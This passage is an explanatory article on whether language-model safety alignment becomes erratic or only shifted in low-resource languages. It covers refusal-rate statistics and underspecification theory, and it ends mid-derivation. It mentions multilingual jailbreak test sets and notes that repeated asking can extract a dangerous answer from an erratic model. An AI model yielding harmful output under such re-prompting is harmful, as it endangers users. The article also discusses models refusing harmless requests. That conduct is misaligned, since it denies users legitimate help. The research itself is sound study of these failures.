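# Is AI alignment less stable, or only shifted, in underrepresented contexts?

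## Background: alignment training and where its data is thin

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge of language and the world. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and express the values its developer intends. Most post-training data is in English and a few other widely used languages, but people use the assistants in many more. Where this data is thin, a model may behave consistently but differently from how it behaves in English, or its behavior may change from one attempt to the next.

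### How training produces aligned behavior

Developers pretrain a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next piece of text well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur on the web.

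Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to produce similar answers. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. Developers then add preference training, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same request and developers train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

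*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined several training methods over six rounds of post-training. Annotators compared responses from two different models and rated on a four-step scale how much better the preferred one was. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers to each prompt, and used the selected answers for supervised fine-tuning. The last training step was direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reinforcement-learning loop.

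Each of these steps changes the model's weights in response to particular examples, and the model generalizes from those examples to every other input. None of the steps guarantees that a rule will hold in every language.

"Aligned" has broader meanings in the literature, but here it means refusing harmful requests, helping with harmless ones and expressing the intended values. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), calls a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so a refusal policy can fail either by complying with a harmful request or by turning away a harmless one. A model's answers also reflect values when the request isn't dangerous, for example when a user asks how far an adult daughter should defer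 to her parents.

### How unevenly the data covers languages

English makes up about 42.6% of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers draw pretraining text. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) puts the share of Swahili, which more than 100 million people speak, at about 0.01%. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, reports that about 90% of Common Crawl's text comes from twenty of the roughly 7,000 languages in use worldwide. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

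The number of people who speak a language does not explain the imbalance. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' shares of the web and of Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI datasets, with their shares of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of speakers | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of Hugging Face dataset volume |
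|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

For both languages the distortion is greater in the datasets that people build for AI than on the web at large.

Post-training data is harder to inspect because developers rarely publish it. Llama 3, since overtaken by newer models, is an exception. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that multilingual data made up 3.01% of the supervised fine-tuning examples and 5.19% of the preference comparisons, while general English made up 81.99% of the comparisons. The multilingual fine-tuning data covered seven languages: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Human annotators supplied only 2.4% of it, or about seven in every ten thousand fine-tuning examples overall. These fine-tuning figures describe the data Meta collected to make the model helpful, and don't show how its safety examples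 were divided among languages.

Public datasets have the same slant. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, describe supervised fine-tuning datasets as overwhelmingly English-centric, and Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, say the same about post-training as a whole.

### Resource tiers

Researchers usually handle this unevenness by sorting languages into high-, medium- and low-resource tiers. A low-resource language has little text available for training, but there is no common cutoff. The table compares the schemes in *BYOL*, *EuroAlpaca* (2026), which adapts instruction data to European languages, and *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search.

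| Scheme | What it counts | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamir and colleagues | Words of curated web text | Up to 2 billion | 2 to 100 billion | Over 100 billion |
| *EuroAlpaca* | Tokens (word pieces) of clean text | Under 100 million | 100 million to 5 billion | 5 billion or more |
| *MLAIRE* | Class in a taxonomy from 2020 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 |

Studies classify the same languages differently, which makes their findings harder to compare. Basque is a medium-resource language in *EuroAlpaca*, a high-resource language in *MLAIRE*, and the low-resource case study of *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). Several safety studies call any language with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl low-resource, which includes Swahili, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, place Swahili in the middle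 because researchers have built a fair number of datasets for it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, calls the definition of low-resource languages "somewhat arbitrary". Findings about "low-resource languages" are therefore best read as findings about the particular languages tested.

Tiers also measure how much text a language has, not how many people speak it. Zamir and colleagues point to Icelandic, which has few speakers but a strong web presence, and Saraiki, which has millions of speakers but very little web presence. The tiers don't count post-training examples either, and a language can have billions of words on the web but hardly any demonstrations of a good refusal.

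### Safety data and safety research

Fewer safety datasets cover languages with fewer resources. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) surveyed datasets for testing safety in languages other than English. It used the 2020 taxonomy, which runs from class 5 (abundant text, labeled data and institutional support) down to class 0 (virtually no digital text). Of the datasets, 89.7% included at least one class 5 language and 7.7% included one from class 0. The review also cites an earlier catalog of safety datasets, in which 78.5% were in English only.

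Safety research is concentrated in the languages with the most data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much safety research as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which also covered some thirty other languages. As the field grew, the number by which English-only papers exceeded all others rose from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, though the ratio was a little over three to one in both 2023 and 2024. About half of the English-only papers don't name the language studied. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the large machine-learning conferences, so the imbalance elsewhere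 may well be worse.

A later review with a different search reached a similar result. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) classed 189 of 207 safety studies as English-only or English-dominant. Only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

Developers' reports give limited information about multilingual safety work. Yong and colleagues found system reports for 24 leading models on a popular public ranking. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). Some developers may do such work without reporting it.

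### Underrepresented contexts within a language

An underrepresented context is any language, dialect, culture, topic or situation with few examples in the post-training data. Most of the evidence is about language, partly because examples are easiest to count by language, but many underrepresented contexts occur within well-covered languages.

Post-training data covers dialects unevenly. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, such as spellings in *-ize* and *-ise*, and counted them in 21 public post-training datasets. American forms made up 76% of the nearly 29 million occurrences, and 87% in data used to teach safety preferences. Spelling is a modest marker of dialect, and these counts measure exposure, not behavior. Still, British English is a standard variety with a vast written record, so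 less prestigious varieties are presumably even less well represented. Informal registers are presumably underrepresented too. Lucas and colleagues observe that training corpora draw mainly on formal web text, while speakers of Hausa and Javanese do much of their writing on social media and messaging platforms.

Training data can include little from a culture even when it includes plenty of text in the language. In Southeast Asia, for example, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker regards as having adopted Western values. Yong and colleagues use this example to show why a translated list of English slurs is not enough. Similarly, the training data may contain few examples of requests in fluent English that depend on a caste insult or a sectarian code word. Translating more examples does little to fill this gap, because a translated example keeps the cultural setting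 of the original. Meta gave that as one reason for mostly avoiding machine-translated data when it trained Llama 3.

Safety data coverage also varies by topic. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets covering Hausa, Swahili or French. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and nothing on self-harm in Hausa even in translation. The gaps do not simply follow the tiers, since Swahili has native data on misinformation, from a project around an election, while French has none. The audit covers named research datasets, so developers may hold private data that fills some of these gaps.

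### A steady difference or an erratic one

Suppose a parent in Mombasa asks an assistant, in Swahili, which medicines in the house would be dangerous in a large dose. Someone thinking of suicide could ask the same question. When asked in English, the assistant names the main risks, suggests locking the medicines away and gives a crisis line number. Now suppose the parent asks the question in Swahili ten times, each time in a new conversation. All ten replies might list the medicines and leave out the crisis line, which is arguably worse than the English answer but consistent. Or three replies might be refusals, five might resemble the English answer, and two might give lethal quantities.

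A single answer to a prompt cannot show whether a model's alignment is less stable or only shifted. Zhang and colleagues gave 4,900 harmless sentence-completion prompts about social groups to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in English and in Swahili. The model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, which is clear evidence of a difference between the languages. But they took only one completion per prompt, with the randomness setting at zero so that the model would always produce its most probable continuation. In ordinary use, assistants are normally set to pick among likely continuations at random, so the experiment could not show how much the Swahili answers would vary there.

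How much testing is enough depends on whether alignment is shifted or less stable. If every Swahili reply leaves out the crisis line, the first test reveals it. If two replies in ten contain lethal quantities, a single test misses the problem 80% of the time, and ten independent tests all miss it about 11% of the time. A model can therefore pass all ten tests and still fail every day once thousands of people use it.

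Users can learn to work around an assistant that is predictably too cautious in their language, or warn each other about it. They can do little about one whose advice changes each time they ask the same question, and someone who wants a dangerous answer only has to keep asking. A developer who finds a steady error also knows which way to correct it, and a few samples are enough to check whether the correction worked. An erratic model may look acceptable on average even though a minority of its replies are harmful. The two problems can also occur together. For example, a model may refuse less often in Swahili than in English and also be less predictable about when it refuses.

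## Telling a shifted average from a wider spread

A model's behavior can change in its center, as when it refuses less often, or in its spread, as when it refuses less predictably. We can define both by counting each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. For a given model, language and randomness setting, each prompt has a probability *p* of being refused in a new conversation. The center for a language is the refusal rate, which is the average of *p* over a set of prompts. For a survey question with a numerical scale, the center is the mean answer.

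Spread is how much behavior varies around its average. It is usually measured as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A figure for spread means little unless researchers state whether they measured it across repeated answers, wordings, languages or training runs.

### Four kinds of variation

Sampling variance is variation between one model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Rewording variance is variation between a model's answers to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. A between-language difference is the gap between a model's average answers to the same question in two languages. Between-run variance is variation between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data samples.

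Each can occur without the others. The table uses the question about which medicines in the house would be dangerous in a large dose.

| Kind | What changes | A case with only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | Only the random draw | The model refuses half the time, whatever the wording, language or training run |
| Rewording variance | The wording | The model always refuses "Tell me which..." and always answers "Could you tell me which...", in both languages and in every run |
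| Between-language difference | The language | The model always refuses in English and always answers in Swahili, in every wording and every run |
| Between-run variance | The random seed in training | One run yields a model that always refuses, and another yields one that always answers, in both languages and every wording |

Real measurements can come close to these pure cases. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Ten repeats of one prompt all gave the same answer, but 25 of 29 variants of the prompt gave an answer other than the model's most common one. They ran the model at deterministic settings, so its answers to a repeated prompt may vary more in ordinary use. Some variants also changed the tone from neutral to friendly or combative, not just the wording. *Within-Model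 vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on one measure, fluency. The choice of prompt explained about 4% of the variance in models' fluency, while repeated sampling from the same model explained about 34%.

Rewording variance depends heavily on which rewordings a study includes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. They ran each wording only once, so their estimate of rewording variance can include sampling variance, and they treat the estimate as an upper bound.

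The rewordings must also keep the task, the content and the answer format constant, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out. Translations can fail to do this. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, examined MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and found that the Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car is about warming the car up. If a model refuses the English question but answers the Bengali one, this isn't evidence of a difference between languages, because the questions differ.

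Between-language differences can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model always refuses the first 50 of 100 prompts in English and always answers the rest, but does the reverse in Swahili. Its refusal rate is 50% in both languages, so comparing the rates would miss that it treats every prompt differently in Swahili than in English.

Machine-learning researchers use "variance" for both between-run variance and sampling variance, so the two are easy to confuse. Between-run variance is the classical usage, and researchers measure it by retraining a model many times and comparing the results. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead kept each model fixed and generally took at least 30 samples per question. Users never see between-run variance because they only use the model that a company releases. But if between-run variance were high in Swahili and low in English,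 the training recipe would determine the model's behavior in English and leave it to chance in Swahili, even though each finished model could still behave consistently.

### The variance of a yes-or-no decision

When a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the sampling variance of its decision is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the model always refuses or never does, and it peaks at 0.25 when the two are equally likely. Some studies report response entropy instead:

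H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is also zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.7, the variance is 0.21 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If there are more than two possible decisions, such as refusing, partly complying and fully complying, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them.

Over a whole set of prompts, the law of total variance splits the variation in two:

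total variance = average within-prompt variance + variance between prompts

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this law to tests of language models. If *P* is the overall refusal rate, the average within-prompt variance is the average of *p* − *p*², which equals *P* minus the average of *p*². The variance between prompts is the average of *p*² minus *P*². The two add up to *P* − *P*², or *P*(1 − *P*). The total therefore depends only on the overall refusal rate, and any further information about stability must come from how the total divides between the two parts. If a study asks each question in several wordings, the within-prompt part divides again, into sampling variance and rewording variance.

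Suppose a model always refuses 70% of the prompts in language A and never refuses the other 30%, while in language B it refuses every prompt with probability 0.7. Both languages have a refusal rate of 70% and a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but only in A does the model always make the same decision when a prompt is repeated. In A, all of the variance is between prompts, because each prompt's refusal probability *p* is either 1 or 0. In B, all of it is within prompts, because every prompt has the same *p*.

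Variance between prompts is often desirable, since a good model treats harmful and harmless requests differently. If 70% of the prompts are harmful and the rest harmless, the model may behave flawlessly in A, while in B it complies with 30% of the harmful requests and refuses 70% of the harmless ones.

A researcher who sends 100 prompts once each gets about 70 refusals in both A and B, so she needs to send each prompt twice to distinguish them. In A, a prompt gets the same answer both times, so no pairs conflict. In B, each answer has a 70% chance of being a refusal, so about 42 of the 100 pairs conflict (the chance of a conflict is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

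Sampling more answers per prompt makes it easier to separate real differences between models from random variation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues simulated test results in which a single trait determined how safe each model was, then measured how much of the variance they could trace to that trait. With one answer per prompt they recovered 24%, because random flips hid the rest. With ten answers they recovered 73%, and with thirty, more than 85%.

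Turning the randomness off does not solve the problem. Wang points out that lowering the randomness setting can change a model's average score as well as its noise, whereas averaging over repeated answers leaves the expected score unchanged. With the randomness off, the model in language B could refuse every prompt, because refusing is always its more likely decision. The measured refusal rate would then be 100%, with no variation.

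### How a shifted center can look like instability

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts in English and 70% in Swahili. The average variance among repeated answers to the same prompt cannot exceed the total variance, so it is at most about 0.02 (0.98 × 0.02) in English and 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30) in Swahili. Raw variance could be ten times as high in Swahili merely because the refusal rate there is closer to one half. Entropy and the share of prompts with conflicting answers have the same weakness. The effect also appears when comparing individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) found that prompts with higher compliance rates scored lower on a stability index in each of four models. Since the models refused most prompts, arithmetic alone would produce much of that pattern.

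Value surveys have the same problem. On a scale from L to H with mean answer M, the largest possible variance is (H − M)(M − L), apart from a small-sample factor, according to *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*. On a scale from 1 to 10, the maximum is 20.25 when the mean is 5.5, 8 when the mean is 9, and zero when the mean is at either end of the scale. With L = 0, H = 1 and M = *p*, the formula becomes *p*(1 − *p*).

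Psychologists studying neuroticism had to tell a shifted average from a wider spread. People who score high on neuroticism report more negative moods, and their negative moods also seemed to vary more. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of 11 datasets in which the average correlation between neuroticism and variability was 0.28. The correlation dropped to a non-significant 0.05 once the analysts divided each person's variability by the maximum possible at that person's mean.

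For refusals, the matching correction is to divide the average within-prompt variance by *P*(1 − *P*). The ratio is 0 if each prompt always gets the same decision, and 1 if every prompt has the same chance of a refusal. Suppose the within-prompt variance is 0.015 in English and 0.10 in Swahili, with the refusal rates still at 98% and 70%. The raw variance is almost seven times as high in Swahili, but the ratio is 0.77 in English and 0.48 in Swahili, so the Swahili decisions are more repeatable relative to the maximum variance possible at their refusal rate.

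Fleiss' kappa is an agreement coefficient that expresses the same correction. Statisticians use it to measure how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and a model's repeated answers can take the place of the raters. Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Rating experiments in forestry*, used kappa to study how far forestry workers agree on which trees to fell. They give a form of it that suits refusals. If the model refuses a prompt *s* times in *r* answers, then

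κ = 1 − [average over prompts of *s*(*r* − *s*) / *r*(*r* − 1)] / *P*(1 − *P*)

The term in square brackets estimates the average within-prompt variance, so kappa is 1 minus the ratio. A kappa of 1 means perfect repeatability, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance at that refusal rate.

| Behavior | Refusal rate | Within-prompt variance | Chance that two answers agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
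| Always refuses 98 prompts in 100, never the other 2 | 98% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Refuses every prompt with probability 0.98 | 98% | 0.02 | 96% | 0 |
| Language A | 70% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Language B | 70% | 0.21 | 58% | 0 |

If a model refuses every English prompt with probability 0.98 and every Swahili prompt with probability 0.7, kappa is 0 in both languages. Swahili users get many more conflicting answers, but the lower refusal rate is enough to explain them. If the model instead always refuses the same 98 prompts in English but refuses each Swahili prompt with probability 0.7, as in language B, kappa falls from 1 to 0. The lower refusal rate cannot explain that fall, because the model could have refused the same 70% of prompts every time, as in language A.

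### Limits of the correction

Kappa can be misleading by itself. A model that refuses every prompt with probability 0.98 agrees with itself 96% of the time but has a kappa of 0. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem becomes evident in Cohen's kappa, a version for two raters, once one category covers more than about 60% of cases. Refusals usually exceed that share in tests with harmful prompts.

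An alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, largely avoids the paradox, but it again depends on the average. For a model that refuses every prompt with the same probability, AC1 is 0.96 when that probability is 0.98 and 0.28 when it is 0.7.

The paradox arises because kappa depends on how much the prompts differ as well as on how repeatable the answers are. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) distinguish agreement (how close repeated judgments are) from reliability (how well the judgments distinguish cases). A set of very similar harmful prompts can give a low kappa in any language, so kappas are comparable only when the prompts are the same. For a single prompt, the correction gives no information because *p*(1 − *p*) divided by itself is always 1.

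Dividing by the maximum can also correct too much. Wenzel and colleagues object that it gives great weight to tiny variations near the ends of a scale, without a theoretical reason. They cite earlier work in which this correction failed to remove the link with the mean in about half of the datasets and reversed it in about a third. They kept the raw measure and switched to the balance of positive and negative moods, which bunches up less at the end of the scale. They then found a medium-sized association between neuroticism and variability. Researchers who study refusals would do best to report raw within-prompt variance alongside kappa and, where possible, to compare languages with similar refusal rates.

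### Hard cases

A model's answers may vary because its users' norms vary. Suppose its advice on how far an adult daughter should defer to her parents depends on what users have told it about their families. The advice varies widely across users, but it may always be the same for any one user. If it is, then by the law of total variance, applied to users instead of prompts, all of the variance is between users, and the model is adapting to them rather than being unstable. It would be unstable if one user got conflicting advice after giving the same details each time.

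Spread is harder to judge when users give no details. A model might answer a contested moral question one way in 60% of conversations and the other way in 40%, matching how opinion divides among speakers of the language. This is sampling variance, but the developer may intend it. Whether spread is a failure of alignment depends on the target behavior. The target is a single decision when a user requests a lethal dose, but it may be a range of views when a society disagrees on a moral question.

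Low response entropy is not a sign of safety, because a model that always fails in the same way has no spread even though its average is wrong. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 model configurations and found that the safer ones tended to have higher response entropy, with a correlation of 0.59, while xAI's Grok models failed more consistently. Differences in refusal rate alone would have produced the opposite result, because the less safe models had refusal rates closer to one half and so had more room to vary.

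Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into squared bias, which captures consistent failure, and variance. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error. If all the prompts in the earlier example are harmful, the mean squared error is 0.30 in both languages. In A, all of it is squared bias, while in B, 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance, which gives an error-incoherence of 70%. They present the measure as comparable across error levels, but for refusals it can change with the average refusal rate. A model that refuses each harmful prompt with probability 0.98 has an error-incoherence of 98%, compared with 70% in B, so a lower refusal rate can make a model's errors look more coherent.

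Researchers need to choose the outcome that matters before they measure its spread, because a model's wording can vary while its decision stays the same. One refusal may apologize and the next may cite a policy, but the variance in whether the model refuses is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that more than half of the harmful prompts received the same label in all 20 sampling settings, though the text of the replies could differ. Labels can also be too coarse. A researcher who labels every reply about medicines as an answer will miss the difference between a reply with a crisis line number and one with lethal quantities.

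### What would count as evidence

To show that alignment is less stable in an underrepresented context, a study needs repeated answers to identical prompts in that context and in a comparison language, using the same model and settings. The strongest evidence would be higher within-prompt variance together with a lower kappa. If the variance rises but kappa does not fall, users get more conflicting answers, but the shifted average alone may be the cause. Higher rewording variance is also evidence of lower stability, provided that native speakers have checked the meaning of the prompts and the researchers have separated out the sampling variance. Higher between-run variance shows that the training recipe gives less predictable results in that context, but it does not show whether any one model is erratic.

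Scoring errors can look like instability. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal, and it may be less accurate in some languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters on 30 replies per language. Average agreement, measured by another form of kappa, was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.00 in Swahili. These figures are rough because there were so few replies, but if a judge makes more random errors in Bengali, the tested model will seem more erratic in Bengali than it is.

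Much of the usual evidence can show only that a model's average has shifted, not that its answers vary more. Examples include a higher rate of harmful answers in a low-resource language, a different mean answer to a survey question, and any result based on one answer per prompt. Researchers also need enough data to detect a shifted average. Wang calculates that if researchers treat the scores as independent, two models that each solve about half the questions on a 164-question coding test must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Researchers can use the same method to compare a model's answers to a prompt and its translation.

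To support the claim that alignment has only shifted, a study must also repeat its prompts and find that the model gives the same decision about as reliably as it does in English.

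## What theory predicts for inputs unlike the training data

A model faces a distribution shift when the inputs it receives in use, or the right outputs for them, follow a different pattern from its training data. Much of the theory concerns covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a shift where P(x), how often each input x occurs, differs between training and use, while P(y | x), the right output y for each input, stays the same.

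If the training data contains requests for a lethal dose only in English, the same request in Swahili is a case of covariate shift, because the input changes but the right response is still a refusal. For a question such as how far an adult daughter should defer to her parents, P(y | x) may change too, because the right answer varies by place if the developer wants the advice to fit the user's society. A model that answered exactly as it does in English would then be stable but give the wrong advice.

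One theoretical prediction about covariate shift is that a model's behavior becomes arbitrary where its training data is thin. The opposing prediction is that the behavior moves toward a fixed default.

### Why thin data could make behavior erratic

The argument that models behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs depends on three assumptions. The first is that training data doesn't fully determine a model's behavior, so many different models fit the data equally well. The second is that these models behave differently on inputs unlike the data. The third is that accidents of training, such as the random starting weights or the order of the examples, decide which model the developer gets. If all three are true, retraining a model will change its behavior on unfamiliar inputs but hardly affect its behavior on familiar ones.

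*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on familiar data. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model. The early growth rate depends only on β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so early case counts cannot distinguish such pairs. In the simulation, two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

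D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which retrained copies of a model fail in different ways, from structural failure, in which the training data favors the wrong rule. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks predict cancer in the training images. Every retrained copy should make that mistake, so the average behavior shifts but varies little between runs.

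To detect underspecification, they retrained the same model many times, changing little more than the random seed, and confirmed that the copies did equally well on familiar data. They then ran stress tests on inputs that differ from the training data in some relevant way. The table gives results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one. The BiT copies shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning, so they are the closer parallel to post-training.

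| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

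Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy and made it vary far more across seeds. The lower accuracy does not explain the wider spread, because the variance of a correct-or-incorrect outcome, *P*(1 − *P*), is about 0.18 at 75.9% accuracy and 0.16 at 19.7%. Unusual settings lowered accuracy almost as much but widened the spread only slightly, so the size of a shift in average accuracy is a poor guide to the change in spread.

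Individual predictions differed more than these averages suggest. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the familiar images and 51% of those with unusual settings. Less accurate models have more chances to disagree, so D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether some copies were systematically better than others. The differences in accuracy were larger than randomly scattered errors would produce on the images with unusual settings, but not on the familiar ones.

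Their medical tests more closely resemble the case of an underrepresented group. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

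The evidence from skin images was weaker. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall, but this was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types tested. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected standard deviations between seeds from other studies of medical images, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scores from 0 to 1. They expect the overall variation to shrink in larger test sets, while variation within subgroups may remain substantial.

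D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed much more in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7. The task did not determine how much a model should rely on gender, so this reliance depended on the random seeds used in training.

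However, models that fit the training data equally well do not always diverge on other inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data about connected points. It found that separately trained copies largely agreed with each other even as their errors grew under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, so their predictions had shifted in similar ways.

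### How the number of examples affects the spread

Linear regression shows how between-run variance can depend on the amount of data. Suppose each training example gives a score that equals a true value plus random noise with variance σ². Let X be a table with one row per example and one column per input feature, and let x be the features of a new input. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that make the squared errors on the training examples as small as possible. If researchers redrew the noise and refitted the model many times, the variance of its prediction ŷ for x would be

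Var(ŷ) = σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The factor after σ² is small if many training examples resemble x and large if few do. In the simplest case, the only feature is an example's context, and the model estimates a separate average for each context. XᵀX then contains only the number of examples in each context, and the formula reduces to σ²/n, where n is the number of examples in the context of x. The standard deviation is 0.03σ with 1,000 English examples and 0.32σ, or ten times as large, with 10 Swahili examples. The predictions are correct on average in both languages, so having fewer examples makes them more variable but doesn't bias them.

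This spread is across regressions refit on new data. A single fitted regression always gives the same prediction for the same input, so it has no sampling variance.

If a context has no examples, XᵀX has no inverse and the formula breaks down, because infinitely many weight settings fit the data equally well. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the between-run variance in this case for models that fit their training data exactly. Training doesn't change the weights in directions in which the training inputs do not vary, so the weights keep their random starting values there. The variance is α²‖P_N x‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and P_N x is the part of the new input that lies in those directions. Starting with smaller weights therefore reduces the variance without adding any information about the context.

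Young also describes training that produces no disagreement between runs, no matter how little information the data contains. In terms of languages, suppose all the training examples are in English, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the right answer in Swahili is to refuse. A network could learn the result from one Swahili example but not from any amount of English data. With only English data, the best possible prediction is to refuse in Swahili with probability 0.5. Young proves that between-run disagreement tends to zero for networks trained well enough on many small prediction tasks, because they all approach that same probability. Each network then has the highest possible sampling variance.

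*JUCAL* (2026), a method for adjusting the probabilities of a group of models, distinguishes the same two situations. Either every model spreads its probability across several answers, or each model gives one answer a high probability but the answer differs between models. The group's average probabilities are the same in both cases.

Models can give consistent answers even when missing information leaves several answers reasonable. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on programming tasks with vague descriptions. For 50% to 73% of the tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten sampled programs behaved identically, even though the descriptions allowed other interpretations. The missing information in these tests was absent from the prompt, not from the training data.

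### How a penalty turns spread into a shifted center

The regression so far estimates each context separately. Many training methods instead favor solutions in which contexts resemble each other, and a penalty can represent this. Suppose a model already knows the average *m* over all contexts and estimates how far one context differs from it, *d*, by minimizing

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *m* − *d*)² + λ*d*²

The sum runs over the *n* examples from that context, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward the shared average. The solution is

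*d* = *n*/(*n* + λ) × (*ȳ* − *m*)

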